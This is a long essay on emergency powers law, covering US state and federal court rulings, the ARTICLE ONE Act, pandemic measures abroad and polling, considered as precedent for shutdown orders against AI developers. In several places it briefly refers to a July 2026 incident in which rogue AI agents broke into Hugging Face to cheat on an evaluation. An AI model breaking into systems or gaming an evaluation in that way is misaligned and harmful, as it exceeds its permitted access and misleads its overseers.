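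In *Wisconsin Legislature v. Palm* (2020), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled four to three against Andrea Palm, a health official who had ordered everyone in the state to stay at home and closed nonessential businesses, with violations punishable by up to 30 days in jail. Palm relied on a statute that let her department take "all emergency measures necessary to control communicable diseases". The court ruled against her on two grounds. First, an order that bound everyone in Wisconsin, including people who had not yet arrived, was a "rule" under the state's administrative law, and Palm had not followed the procedure for making rules. She could have used a quicker version of that procedure, which requires no notice or hearings and produces a rule that lasts 150 days. Second, the order went beyond the disease statute, which allowed the department to quarantine people who were infected or suspected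 of being infected, but not the whole population.

The rulemaking ground would apply to any Wisconsin agency in any kind of emergency. However, an order directed to a specifically named person is not a rule, and this exception would matter a good deal for AI. A shutdown order addressed to one company would probably fall under the exception, but an order to all data centres probably would not.

Chief Justice Patience Roggensack left the governor's own emergency powers alone. She wrote that "there is no time for debate" when a forest fire breaks out, but that a governor cannot rely on emergency powers indefinitely in a pandemic that lasts for months. AI agents that break into a company over a week look much more like the fire than the pandemic.

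Wisconsin was the only state where a court ended a stay-at-home order, according to the Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2020). The ruling took effect at once, except for school closures (Henning and Grosz, *Wisconsin Legislature v. Palm*, 2020). But Dane County, which includes the state capital, promptly adopted most of the order's language as a local order (Axley, *Wisconsin Supreme Court Invalidates Safer at Home Order*). Michigan's health department likewise reissued many of Governor Whitmer's restrictions under the public health code within days.

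Kentucky's highest court ruled for the governor and then, nine months later, for the legislature. In *Beshear v. Acree* (November 2020), it upheld Governor Andy Beshear's COVID-19 orders because the legislature had given him the power to issue them, and it noted that the legislature could take that power back. Legislators did so in February 2021, over his veto. Beshear sued, arguing that the state constitution gave him emergency authority that no statute could remove. He objected in particular to a provision requiring the attorney general's approval before he could suspend a law. A trial judge blocked the new laws while the case went on.

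In *Cameron v. Beshear* (2021), the Kentucky Supreme Court unanimously told a judge to lift an injunction against new laws limiting the governor's emergency powers. The justices agreed that Governor Beshear could sue without waiting for the attorney general to refuse him something, but found that the judge had misapplied the law in granting the injunction. They did not decide whether the laws were constitutional (Louisville Public Media, 2021), but described them as lawfully passed. In practice, the ruling leaves a Kentucky governor with whatever emergency powers the legislature chooses to grant, for disease or any other emergency.

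In *Holcomb v. Bray* (2022), the Indiana Supreme Court unanimously struck down a law that let a committee of legislative leaders call the legislature into session during an emergency. The part-time legislature had passed the law in April 2021, over Governor Eric Holcomb's veto, after being unable to meet while his emergency continued. The state constitution lets the governor call special sessions. The legislature can set the dates of its own sessions, but it must do so by law and can't leave the choice to a committee. This reasoning applies to emergencies of any kind. Indiana's legislators can still limit a governor's powers in advance, but to respond to a particular emergency they need a scheduled session or a special session called by the governor.

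Michigan is the outlier on whether emergency statutes delegate too much power to governors. Williams and Sevor found that only eight state high courts had decided the question, and that most had upheld the statutes. In North Dakota, for example, a cosmetologist challenged the closure of hair salons and lost. Federal rules on the separation of powers do not bind the states, so a ruling in one state is a poor guide to how courts in other states will rule.

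### Worship and comparable activities

In October 2020 Governor Andrew Cuomo of New York drew coloured zones around clusters of infection in Brooklyn and Queens. Religious services could admit ten people in a red zone and 25 in an orange one, even in churches that seated a thousand. Businesses the state considered essential, including acupuncturists and campsites, had no cap. The Catholic diocese and an Orthodox Jewish organisation asked the US Supreme Court to suspend the limits.

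In *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn v. Cuomo* (November 2020), the Supreme Court voted five to four to block New York's limits on attendance at religious services. Earlier that year it had refused similar requests from churches in California and Nevada, also by five to four, but Justice Amy Coney Barrett had since replaced Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg. A rule that is neutral towards religion usually survives a challenge. The majority thought New York's rule was not neutral, so the state had to show that the rule was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, a test known as strict scrutiny. The majority accepted that slowing COVID-19 was a compelling interest, but held that the rule was not narrowly tailored because the state could have tied attendance to the size of the building and nobody had linked an outbreak to these congregations.

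*Tandon v. Newsom* (April 2021) went further. California had limited gatherings in private homes to three households, which stopped some Bible study groups from meeting. The limit applied equally to dinner parties, and the dissenters thought that was enough to satisfy the Constitution. The five-justice majority compared the Bible groups with hair salons, cinemas and restaurants, where more households could mix. It held that strict scrutiny applies whenever a rule treats any comparable secular activity better than religious exercise. Whether activities are comparable depends on the risk they pose, not on people's reasons for gathering.

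The same test would apply to a curfew after a riot, since it isn't specific to pandemics. It makes any emergency order with many exemptions easier to challenge in court if the order also restricts worship. A shutdown order against an AI developer would rarely restrict worship, so the company would more likely plead free speech or loss of property. Neither ruling settles how those claims would fare.

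### Federal agencies and borrowed statutes

The federal cases concerned old statutes that agencies had put to new uses. In September 2020 the CDC banned many evictions nationwide, relying on a 1944 law that allows regulations to stop the spread of disease between states. The law's examples include fumigation, pest extermination and the destruction of infected animals. A federal judge ruled against the ban in May 2021 but suspended her ruling during the appeal. In June the Supreme Court left the ban in place by five to four. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who cast the fifth vote, said he thought the ban was unlawful but was letting it stand because it was about to expire. After it expired, the CDC issued a narrower version on 3 August. President Biden said the litigation would at least give rental aid time to reach tenants. In *Alabama Association of Realtors v. HHS*, the Court ended the new ban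 by six to three, 23 days after it was issued.

In November 2021, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces, used an emergency procedure to require large employers to have their staff vaccinated or tested weekly. The rule covered 84 million people. In *NFIB v. OSHA* (January 2022), six Supreme Court justices blocked it. They reasoned that Congress had given the agency power over occupational hazards, and that COVID-19 was a hazard of ordinary life that also spread at home and at sporting events.

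On the same day, in *Biden v. Missouri*, five justices allowed the health department to require vaccination for staff at hospitals and nursing homes that take Medicare and Medicaid money. Chief Justice John Roberts and Kavanaugh, who voted against the OSHA rule, voted for this one. The two requirements were much alike, except that the health department's resembled its normal work. The statute let the department set conditions for patients' health and safety, and it had long set detailed ones, including rules on infection control.

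*Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) concerned student debt rather than a health measure. A 2003 law allowed the education secretary to "waive or modify" student aid rules in a national emergency, and the Biden administration used it in August 2022 to announce a plan to cancel about $430 billion in debt. Six justices held that the law allowed only modest adjustments and that the plan was a new programme.

### The major questions doctrine

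Agencies lost these cases partly because of the major questions doctrine, the Supreme Court's rule that they need clear authorisation from Congress for action of vast economic or political significance. The Court first used the name in a majority opinion in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), a case about coal power, though the idea is older. It works roughly like this:

1. The government points to a statute whose words could, read literally, cover what it wants to do.
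2. The judges ask how extraordinary the claimed power is. They look at how much money and how many people are involved, whether anyone has used the statute this way before, and whether the action fits the agency's usual job.
3. If the power is extraordinary, a plausible reading of the words is no longer enough, and the government must find clear authorisation.
4. The judges look for it in the statute, and in the way Congress writes when it does mean to grant such a power. If it isn't there, the action is unlawful.

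One justification is constitutional: Congress makes the laws, so judges should be slow to conclude that it gave this power away. The other is about how people normally use language. In the student debt case, Barrett imagined a parent who hands a babysitter a credit card and tells her to make sure the children have fun. The instruction literally covers a multi-day trip to an amusement park, but no sensible babysitter would book one without more explicit permission.

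The justices have not agreed on which justification is right. The law firm Venable (2026) notes that they have also never settled what counts as vast significance, or whether the doctrine is a special rule or one of the ordinary tools for reading statutes.

The doctrine applies to the president and federal agencies. Governors act under their state constitutions, so the doctrine would affect a national shutdown order but not a governor's order, unless state courts adopted something similar.

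### The tariff ruling

*Learning Resources v. Trump* tested the doctrine on an emergency statute that is not about disease, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president "investigate, block", "regulate" or "prohibit" various transactions, including imports. In 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and used IEEPA to impose tariffs on nearly every country. On 20 February 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court (2026) held by six to three that the act does not authorise tariffs.

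Roberts wrote that the president was basing his tariffs on two words in IEEPA, "regulate" and "importation", which are separated by 16 others. When Congress lets a president impose tariffs, it uses words like "duty" and sets limits, such as a cap of 15 percent for 150 days. No president had used IEEPA to impose tariffs in the half century since it became law. The government predicted that the tariffs would cut the national deficit by $4 trillion, an amount far larger than the student debt plan.

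The government argued that the major questions doctrine shouldn't apply to emergency statutes, because their purpose is to give the president room to respond to the unforeseen. Roberts replied that the Court had already rejected this argument in the student debt case. He also refused an exception for foreign affairs, at least where tariffs are concerned. "There is no major questions exception to the major questions doctrine," he wrote. Kavanaugh argued in dissent that a president who may ban imports must be able to take the milder step of taxing them. The majority answered that a tax is different in kind from a ban because it raises revenue, a power the Constitution gives to Congress.

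Only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Barrett joined the part of Roberts's opinion about major questions. Justice Elena Kagan and two others reached the same result through an ordinary reading of the statute and thought the doctrine unnecessary. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) therefore calls the doctrine more tenuous after the ruling. According to Notice & Comment, a blog on regulatory law, most of the justices now favour Barrett's version, which asks how a reasonable reader would understand the statute in context. Lower courts still use the doctrine, and according to *Meltdown in the Major Questions Doctrine*, a federal court in Pennsylvania recently applied it to the detention of immigrants without bond hearings.

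The ruling therefore adds less to the doctrine than the size of the case might suggest, but it confirms that declaring an emergency doesn't broaden the meaning of a statute's words. It also does not narrow the statute's other verbs. Roberts described blocking imports and prohibiting transactions as the sort of thing IEEPA is for, and an order to stop doing something is closer to those verbs than a tariff was. A federal order that halted the whole industry would probably raise a major question, while one that suspended a single company's model for two weeks probably would not.

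### How long the orders lasted

| Case | Power claimed | Order to ruling | In force meanwhile? | Does the reasoning reach beyond disease? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Certified Questions* | Governor's orders with no time limit | 206 days from first declaration | Yes | Yes |
| *Palm* | Statewide stay-at-home order | 27 days | Yes | Rulemaking ground only |
| *Cameron* | Governor's freedom from new statutory limits | 200 days after the limits took effect | Yes; a judge blocked the limits | Yes |
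| *Holcomb* | Legislature's power to recall itself | Nearly 14 months | Yes, but unused | Yes |
| *Diocese of Brooklyn* | Caps on worship | 50 days | Yes, until Cuomo eased them shortly before the ruling | Yes, for worship |
| *Tandon* | Cap on home gatherings | About 6 months | Yes | Yes, for worship |
| *Realtors* | National eviction ban | Nearly a year; 23 days for the final version | Yes | Yes, for federal powers |
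| *NFIB* | Vaccination or testing at large employers | 69 days | Blocked for about 6 weeks | Yes, for federal powers |
| *Missouri* (upheld) | Vaccination of health workers | 69 days | Blocked in about half the states | Partly: favours an agency's usual work |
| *Nebraska* | Cancelling student debt | 10 months | No | Yes, for federal powers |
| *Learning Resources* | Tariffs | About a year | Yes | Yes, for federal powers |

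Nearly all the orders that took effect quickly, such as the closures, gathering caps, eviction ban and tariffs, stayed in force until the highest court ruled. The vaccine rules and the debt plan took weeks or months to implement, so challengers had time to get lower courts to block them first. Lower courts also ruled against the tariffs in 2025, but the government kept collecting them during the appeals and had taken in more than $200 billion by the end, according to The Regulatory Review.

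Lawyers call this review after the fact. The table may make it look slower than it is, because these disputes all reached a top court. Trial judges can move much faster. In July 2020 a Kentucky judge blocked Beshear's rules for businesses soon after a hearing, although the state's highest court later reversed him (JURIST, *Kentucky Supreme Court upholds governor’s COVID-19 mandates*, 2020). Still, an order that switched off an AI system on the day it was issued would have a good chance of outlasting the incident, even if it later turned out to be unlawful. The Wisconsin case, the quickest of the eleven, took longer than the July break-in at Hugging Face.

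### How far judges should defer

Judges have been much more willing to say that a law does not allow a particular measure than to say that there is no emergency. They doubted that an emergency existed in almost none of these cases. The majority in the Michigan case readily agreed that COVID-19 endangered public safety. In the tariff case, the government argued that courts cannot review a president's declaration of emergency, and the justices ruled against the tariffs without deciding that question.

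The traditional case for deference goes back to *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), in which the Supreme Court upheld a fine for refusing a smallpox vaccination. Roberts drew on it in May 2020 when he voted against the California church, arguing that elected officials must have broad latitude where the science is uncertain and that unelected judges lack the expertise to second-guess them. Another argument for deference rests on what legislators intended. Judge Richard Taranto, who dissented when a lower court ruled against the tariffs, called IEEPA an "eyes-open congressional grant of broad emergency authority", as The Daily Signal's *A Legal Analysis of the Supreme Court’s Tariff Ruling* reports. In his view, Congress knew how much power it was granting and relied on procedural requirements to prevent abuse.

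The opposing argument is that an official who gains power by finding an emergency will find more of them. Justice Robert Jackson made this argument in 1952, when the Court stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills during the Korean War. He wrote that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". Roberts quoted him in the tariff case and noted that the first emergency declared under IEEPA, over the Iranian hostage crisis, was still in force after more than four decades. In *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, Goitein counted nine national emergencies in the first eight months of Trump's second term, a record, and thought that almost all of them were ways around Congress. Writing before the tariff ruling, she wanted both Congress and the Supreme Court to set limits.

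A dispute over a Michigan power station raises the question more directly than any of the pandemic cases. In May 2025 the Department of Energy ordered a utility to keep its 63-year-old J.H. Campbell coal plant running, a week before it was due to close. The department relied on a law that allows temporary orders in wartime or an emergency, although state and federal regulators had already concluded that nobody needed the plant. According to *The President and the Power Grid*, this was the department's first such order without a request from a utility, a state or a grid operator. The company had to rehire workers and buy coal at inflated prices, and its losses passed $100 million within months. The order and its costs are now being litigated in several places.

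The government ordered one facility to keep running, the reverse of a shutdown order. It declared an emergency that the experts did not see, and the utility complied within days. If a judge accepts the department's finding without scrutiny, the utility has little protection, but requiring full proof at the outset would make the law nearly useless when a blackout really is imminent.

Several of the judges in these cases seem to have wanted courts to defer less to officials as an emergency goes on, although they didn't state this as a rule. Roggensack's forest fire example rests on the same idea. Gorsuch made a similar point in the Brooklyn case, writing that even if the constitution had taken a holiday during the pandemic, "it cannot become a sabbatical". This approach would suit a fast AI incident well, since officials would get the benefit of the doubt in the first days and would have to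 produce evidence later.

Evidence of the danger might be hard to produce in an AI disaster, however. In a pandemic, the government collects the case counts and runs many of the laboratories, but in July 2026 the best evidence about the rogue agents was in OpenAI's transcripts. An official defending a shutdown order would often have to prove the danger with records that belong to the company challenging the order.

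## National laws in the United States and other democracies

State legislatures cut back their governors' emergency powers, but Congress did much less to limit the president's. It ended the COVID-19 national emergency in April 2023 and did not change the statutes that the declaration had activated. Other democracies varied more. Some parliaments made pandemic measures subject to a vote, courts in Spain and Canada ruled against governments after they had acted, and measures in Germany and Switzerland survived challenges.

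### How the federal emergency ended

Congress ended the COVID-19 national emergency with a one-sentence resolution, which the House passed by 229 votes to 197 in February 2023 and the Senate by 68 to 23 in March. President Biden had planned to end the emergency himself on 11 May, and his administration had warned that stopping sooner would cause confusion in hospitals, but he signed the resolution on 10 April. Congress had never before ended a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, and this one had only about a month left to run. In 2019 Congress voted twice to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to pay for a border wall, but he vetoed both resolutions.

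Congress's power to end national emergencies is weak partly by accident. The 1976 act originally let both chambers end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can't overturn executive action this way, and in 1985 Congress rewrote the act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. In *Restoring Congressional Oversight over Emergency Powers*, Senate committee testimony for the libertarian Cato Institute, Healy (2024) argued that this reverses the normal lawmaking process, since the president now both proposes a measure and decides whether it stands. *Chadha* does not bind the states, so Pennsylvania's voters were able in 2021 to let their legislature end emergencies by concurrent resolution.

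Senators investigating emergency powers in 1976 were alarmed to find four national emergencies in force. Healy counted 43 in May 2024. By 5 November 2026 the Brennan Center counted 51, according to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026).

Even a symbolic vote is hard to get. The National Emergencies Act lets any member of Congress force a vote on ending an emergency. But Goitein, an emergency powers specialist at the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, points out that each chamber can change that rule. By the autumn of 2025, House leaders had used this power to block every attempt to end emergencies Trump had declared.

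### Emergencies declared since 2025

Presidents declared about seven national emergencies per four-year term between 1981 and January 2025, according to an analysis carried by The Spokesman-Review (2025). Goitein counted nine in Trump's first eight months back in office. The pace then slowed a good deal, and the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists only two more by 24 June 2026, on Venezuelan oil revenue and on Cuba. Trump declared another on 26 August, over the electricity grid. That declaration allows the energy secretary to prohibit dealings with foreign entities that he considers security risks (Willrich, *White House Releases Executive Order Declaring a National Emergency*, 2026).

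Counting declarations misses much of the growth, because one declaration can support any number of later orders. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond 2026) counts orders instead, excluding those under IEEPA, which presidents have long used routinely in foreign policy. In a single year, Trump issued roughly as many as any predecessor had in a whole presidency, at a pace close to the peak of the pandemic. The count is crude, since it includes any executive order or proclamation containing the word "emergency" and omits whatever agencies did on the president's instructions, but the gap between Trump and his predecessors is probably too large for that to matter.

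The subjects of emergency declarations have also changed. According to Goitein, presidents made only five declarations outside IEEPA before 2019, all after sudden events such as the September 11 attacks and Hurricane Katrina. On his first day back in office, Trump declared an energy emergency, claiming that the country produced too little energy. Federal agencies used it to keep coal plants open and shorten environmental reviews. Meanwhile the administration was obstructing wind farms, which Diamond thinks shows that the emergency was a pretext. The declaration also removed the Defense Production Act's usual limits on the president's power to direct investment, because those limits don't apply during a national emergency. On 20 April 2026 Trump issued five determinations that expanded the energy emergency.

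A declaration can also outlast the policy it was made for. A month after the Supreme Court ruled against the IEEPA tariffs, Trump renewed the trade-deficit emergency he had declared to impose them.

### The ARTICLE ONE Act

Under the main reform bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026), a national emergency would end after 30 days unless Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. Emergencies can now continue if Congress does nothing. Each yearly renewal would need the same approval. Congress would also approve the individual powers that the president had named, and could reject one while keeping the rest. This would give Congress more control than the all-or-nothing choice that Weiss criticised in the states.

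The drafters included rules to ensure a vote. A committee that did not report the resolution within ten days would lose control of it, and the Senate could debate it for no more than ten hours, so a minority could not filibuster it. If an attack or disaster physically prevented Congress from meeting, the 30 days would start when it next convened. A president who failed to win approval could not declare another emergency over the same circumstances for the rest of the term.

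That last rule fits AI a little awkwardly. Thirty days is ample for an incident as short as July's break-in at Hugging Face. But if Congress let the emergency lapse because the danger seemed to have passed, and the same system got loose again in the autumn, lawyers could dispute whether those were the "same circumstances".

The bill exempts emergencies that use only IEEPA, which by Healy's figures supported 69 of the 78 declarations made since 1977. Neither the tariff emergencies nor the Iranian one would have needed a vote. Representative Steve Cohen, a Democrat who sponsors the bill with the Republican Chip Roy, complained when they introduced it that "an emergency declared during the Carter Administration should not still be in effect" (Rep. Steve Cohen's office, *Congressmen Cohen and Roy Reintroduce Bipartisan ARTICLE ONE Act Requiring Congressional Approval*, 2026). The Carter emergency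 is the one over Iran, which rests on IEEPA, so the bill would not affect it. The bill would apply to the energy and border emergencies.

Committees have liked the bill more than leaders have:

- In July 2019 a Senate committee approved an early version by 12 votes to 2, according to POGO's *Bipartisan Coalition Urges Senate Leadership to Allow a Vote on Emergency Powers*, a letter from a government watchdog and its allies.
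- A House version introduced in June 2023 cleared committee in September 2024 but never reached the floor, as Congress Docket's *ARTICLE ONE Act* shows.
- Cohen and Roy introduced the current version on 20 August 2026. Roy cited COVID-19, which he thinks exposed the danger of emergency authority that continues indefinitely.

Diamond expects that Trump would almost certainly veto any such bill, which makes the prospects poor before 2029.

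### The case for reform and the case for discretion

Reformers disagree more about how many days an emergency should last without congressional approval than about whether to set a limit. The Brennan Center proposes 30 days, and the Cato Institute proposes about 20, or 90 for IEEPA. The law professors Ilya Somin and Joshua Braver propose 10 to 14 days, depending on whether Congress is in session, and Somin would limit IEEPA actions to 30 or 60 days.

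Goitein is mainly concerned with abuse. An emergency declaration unlocks 137 provisions across federal law, some of which let the president shut down communications facilities or freeze Americans' assets without a judge's approval. She thinks these powers have stayed mostly harmless because presidents restrained themselves, and that a president who did not would face few obstacles. Healy agrees that presidents have shown restraint and adds that nearly 70 percent of the provisions appear never to have been used.

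He also describes how the Treasury used the powers in November 2001 to freeze the accounts of Garad Jama, an American citizen who ran a money-transfer business for Somali immigrants in Minneapolis. Jama could not pay his rent or buy groceries. After nine months and a lawsuit, the government took him off the list for lack of evidence.

Supporters of presidential discretion argue, and Goitein accepts, that an emergency is by definition unexpected, so existing law may not fit it, and that two deliberating chambers cannot always act in time. The ARTICLE ONE Act largely accommodates this by leaving the first 30 days to the president. The remaining dispute is over what should happen when Congress fails to vote. Congress may have judged the emergency unnecessary, or it may be deadlocked over something else, but under the bill the response would end in both cases. Sanctions are the hardest case,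 because the government would have to win dozens of votes a year to keep them, and a foreign regime could wait for Congress to miss one. This is probably the best explanation for the IEEPA exemption.

I don't think the old system's four decades of tolerable performance are much of an argument for discretion after 2025, because the record that made discretion look safe has ended.

### Parliaments that tied measures to a vote

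Elsewhere, the devices and their scope varied widely.

| Place | What changed or was tested | Hazards covered |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 2021 Epidemic Act: a parliamentary committee can block measures | Epidemics only |
| Victoria, Australia | 2021 pandemic law: a minister makes the orders, and Parliament can disallow them | Epidemics only |
| United Kingdom | Coronavirus Act 2020: expired after two years | COVID-19 only |
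| Spain | 2021 rulings: the cabinet's lowest level of emergency cannot support a general lockdown | All |
| Canada | 2024 and 2026 rulings: the government misused the Emergencies Act | All, though the rulings concern public order |
| Germany | 2021 rulings: courts upheld curfews and school closures | Epidemics only |
| Switzerland | Three referendums: voters kept the COVID-19 Act | COVID-19 only |

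In March 2020 Denmark's parliament rushed through an amendment that concentrated epidemic powers in the health minister and was set to expire a year later. The Epidemic Act that replaced it took effect on 1 March 2021. The minister can now impose the heaviest restrictions only against a disease that the government has classed as a critical threat to society, and must first put the rules to a parliamentary committee. A majority of the committee can block them. In urgent cases the minister may act first and consult the committee afterwards. Apart from that exception, the Danish system comes close to the advance approval that Postell wanted for American states.

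Denmark also provides the clearest example of an order that was fast, effective and unlawful. On 4 November 2020 Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen announced that farmers must kill all the country's mink, some 15 million animals, because a mutated form of the virus was spreading from them to people. The government could legally order this only on infected farms and those nearby. It admitted the mistake within a week, but the culling continued and wiped out most of the industry before parliament passed a law authorizing it. A commission of inquiry concluded in 2022 that Frederiksen's announcement had been grossly misleading, though she had not known that it was. The Epidemic Act's committee might not have prevented this, since the problem was that nobody checked the law before the press conference.

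In December 2021 Victoria, the Australian state with the longest lockdowns, passed a pandemic law that moved the power to issue orders from its chief health officer, an unelected official, to the health minister. The old orders depended on a state of emergency with a legal maximum that Parliament kept raising, from six months to 21. Under the new law, the premier declares a pandemic, and the minister must publish reasons for each order and an account of how it affects human rights. Parliament can disallow an order. A declaration lasts up to four weeks at first, and the premier can then extend it by up to three months at a time, with no overall limit. Protesters who filled central Melbourne saw the law as a permanent grab for power. They had a point about the missing limit, but the law made an elected politician answer for each order, which the old one had not.

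### The United Kingdom's expiry date

The UK government introduced the Coronavirus Bill on 19 March 2020, and it became law six days later. The Act was set to expire after two years, with a vote in the House of Commons every six months on whether to keep it, and most of it lapsed in March 2022. But the government imposed the lockdowns in England mainly under the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, which has no expiry date and is still in force. The Coronavirus Act's two-year limit and six-monthly votes therefore did not apply to the main lockdown powers.

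In June 2021 the House of Lords Constitution Committee reported that ministers had made most of the new rules, including the most far-reaching, by regulation, often without Parliament's prior approval. It also criticised official guidance that blurred the difference between advice and law. Ministers chose not to use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, an all-hazards statute with much tighter scrutiny, under which emergency regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses approve them.

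The UK Covid Inquiry's second report, published in November 2025, concluded that the government had done too little, too late. It cited modelling that a lockdown one week earlier could have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England in the first wave. The report also called for time limits on emergency powers and regular reports to Parliament on their use. These findings are compatible because the delay came from ministers' slow decisions, not from Parliament, and ministers had the 1984 act available throughout.

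In the first days of that lockdown, people largely stayed at home before the law required it. Boris Johnson told them to do so on the evening of 23 March 2020, but the regulations took effect on 26 March. In New Zealand, the High Court similarly ruled that the first nine days of the lockdown had been justified but unlawful, because officials had told everyone to stay at home before any order required it.

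### Rulings against governments in Spain and Canada

Spain's constitution provides for three levels of emergency: alarm, exception and siege. The cabinet can declare a state of alarm by itself for 15 days, after which the lower house must approve any extension. A state of exception needs the lower house's approval in advance. In March 2020 the cabinet declared a state of alarm and confined nearly everyone to their homes. In July 2021 the Constitutional Court ruled by six votes to five that the confinement had suspended freedom of movement, which only a state of exception allows, instead of limiting it. In October it also struck down a later six-month extension, partly because parliament had given up its regular control over the measures.

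The dissenters reasonably replied that the law on states of alarm lists epidemics among its grounds, whereas the state of exception, which the majority required, is for breakdowns of public order. The ruling came 16 months after the confinement began, too late to shorten it, but it did undo fines.

The reasoning covers every kind of emergency. It would probably not hinder an order to shut down one company, because such an order restricts only that company. Spain has also used a state of alarm quickly. When air traffic controllers walked out in December 2010, the government declared one the next day and put them under military command, and flights soon resumed.

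Canada's Emergencies Act of 1988 covers disasters such as floods, disease and accidents, along with threats to public order, international crises and war. Justin Trudeau's government first used it on 14 February 2022, against lorry drivers who had blockaded central Ottawa and several border crossings to protest against COVID-19 rules. Banks could freeze protesters' accounts without a court order. Healy cites this power as a warning to Americans about the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). The government revoked the declaration after nine days.

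Canada's Emergencies Act requires a public inquiry after every use. The inquiry into its use against the 2022 trucker blockades concluded in February 2023 that the government had met the legal threshold, though the commissioner, Paul Rouleau, said he reached that view reluctantly. Federal Court judge Richard Mosley disagreed in January 2024. The act allows a public order emergency only if there is a threat of serious violence for a political, religious or ideological purpose and no other law can deal with the situation. Mosley found that economic disruption did not count as serious violence, and that police already had the powers to clear most of the blockades. He also found that the measures violated the protesters' freedom of expression and their protection against unreasonable searches. He admitted that he might have made the same decision had he been in the cabinet at the time. The Federal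 Court of Appeal upheld his ruling in January 2026.

The two tests in the Canadian rulings would affect how a government could respond to an AI incident. AI agents that break into a company to cheat on an evaluation have no political purpose, so the incident would not qualify as a public order emergency, and the government would have to argue that it was an accident under the disaster provisions. It would also have to show that ordinary law, such as a warrant or an injunction, was not enough. But the Canadian emergency ended almost two years before the first judgment, so the courts reviewed it only after the fact, as in the American cases.

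### Where the powers survived

Germany's parliament imposed its restrictions by statute. From 23 April to 30 June 2021, an "emergency brake" applied automatically in any district where the seven-day total of new cases had exceeded 100 per 100,000 people for three days in a row. Residents then faced a night curfew and limits on private meetings, and schools closed above a higher threshold. In November 2021 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the contact rules and the school closures. It recognised a right to schooling for the first time, but held that when the science is uncertain, legislators may judge the danger themselves, provided their judgement is well founded.

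The brake covered only COVID-19, but its design could suit other hazards. Legislators had debated the measures in advance, so there was no question of whether an official had exceeded a vague statute, and no official had to decide when the measures should take effect. The brake worked because everyone could see the case numbers. Nobody has an equivalent number for AI, as Somani and colleagues found when they looked for a threshold for loss of control.

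In December 2020 the English Court of Appeal also upheld its government's main power, ruling in *Dolan* that the 1984 act authorised a national lockdown. It accepted an argument much like the one the Wisconsin Supreme Court had rejected seven months earlier.

Switzerland held three referendums on its COVID-19 law. The Swiss constitution lets the federal government issue emergency ordinances against serious threats of any kind, and the government used this power in the spring of 2020. It used the same power to push through the takeover of the bank Credit Suisse over a weekend in March 2023. Parliament gave many of the pandemic measures an ordinary legal basis in the COVID-19 Act of September 2020, and opponents collected enough signatures to force a vote. Voters approved the act with 60.2 percent in June 2021, an amended version that included the COVID-19 certificate with 62.0 percent that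 November, and an extension with 61.9 percent in June 2023.

Each vote was on a package of measures that included compensation for businesses that had lost income, so some supporters may have been voting for the money. But support did not fall in the second vote, when the campaign was mostly about the certificate, which kept unvaccinated people out of restaurants unless they had recovered or tested negative.

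## What people thought of pandemic emergency powers

Swiss voters voted on their pandemic law three times and kept it each time. Americans never held a national vote, so the evidence about their views comes from surveys, a few experiments and some state ballots. Republicans turned sharply against the restrictions, but most of the surveys don't suggest that the public as a whole had turned against emergency powers, despite the laws passed to curtail them.

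It is also hard to tell what people objected to. A restaurant owner in Pennsylvania in 2021 might have been angry about the closure itself, about Governor Tom Wolf, or about the legislature never having voted on it. Only the last is an objection to emergency powers themselves, and pollsters seldom asked about it.

### Support for restrictions while they lasted

In early April 2020, after forty-seven states had closed nonessential businesses, the Pew Research Center asked 4,917 adults whether they worried more that states would lift restrictions too quickly or not quickly enough. Sixty-six percent said too quickly and 32 percent said not quickly enough, according to *Most Americans worry states will lift coronavirus constraints too quickly, survey finds* (Becker's Hospital Review). Republicans split about evenly.

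In May, 68 percent of respondents worried that states would lift restrictions too quickly. By the summer, cases were rising in many states that had reopened, and Pew asked instead whether states had been lifting restrictions too quickly or too slowly. beSpacific's *Most Americans Say State Governments Have Lifted COVID-19 Restrictions Too Quickly* reports that 69 percent said too quickly and 30 percent said too slowly.

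In August 2021, Pew asked 10,348 adults whether the public health benefits of the restrictions had been worth the costs. Mascarenhas reported in *Most Americans believe the health benefits of Covid-19 restrictions are worth the costs* that 62 percent thought so and 37 percent did not. Most respondents also said that the restrictions had hurt the economy and kept people from living as they wanted, which means many supporters knew about the costs and accepted them.

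In a May 2022 survey, 43 percent of respondents said the country had given about the right amount of priority to protecting public health, while 34 percent said too little and 21 percent too much, according to Langer Research's *SEAN COVID 19 Survey Summary* (2022). But 62 percent said the country had given too little priority to educating schoolchildren, and 46 percent said the same about respecting individuals' choices. Many people seem to have wanted more attention to schools and personal choice without wanting less protection from the virus.

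The next year Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, asked people to choose between pairs of opposing statements about the pandemic. *A Retrospective on Our Tracking of Public Opinion on the Coronavirus Pandemic* reports that more than three in five sided with the statement defending school and business shutdowns. Choosing between two slogans is a crude measure of opinion, especially when a group with a political position writes both.

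These figures don't show a trend, because the questions differed. The 66 percent in April 2020 were afraid of reopening too soon, while the 62 percent in August 2021 were responding to a question about the restrictions' costs and benefits. Still, none of these surveys found a majority against the restrictions as a whole.

### Views in hindsight

The most careful retrospective study is Pew Research Center's *5 Years Later* (2025), which surveyed 9,593 U.S. adults on 21–27 October 2024, drawn from a panel recruited by random sampling of home addresses. Asked about restrictions on public activity in their area, 44 percent said the restrictions had been about right, 38 percent said there should have been fewer and 18 percent said there should have been more. The 62 percent who did not want fewer restrictions are a better guide to whether the public thinks the government went too far than the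 56 percent who thought the level was wrong, because some of that 56 percent wanted stricter rules.

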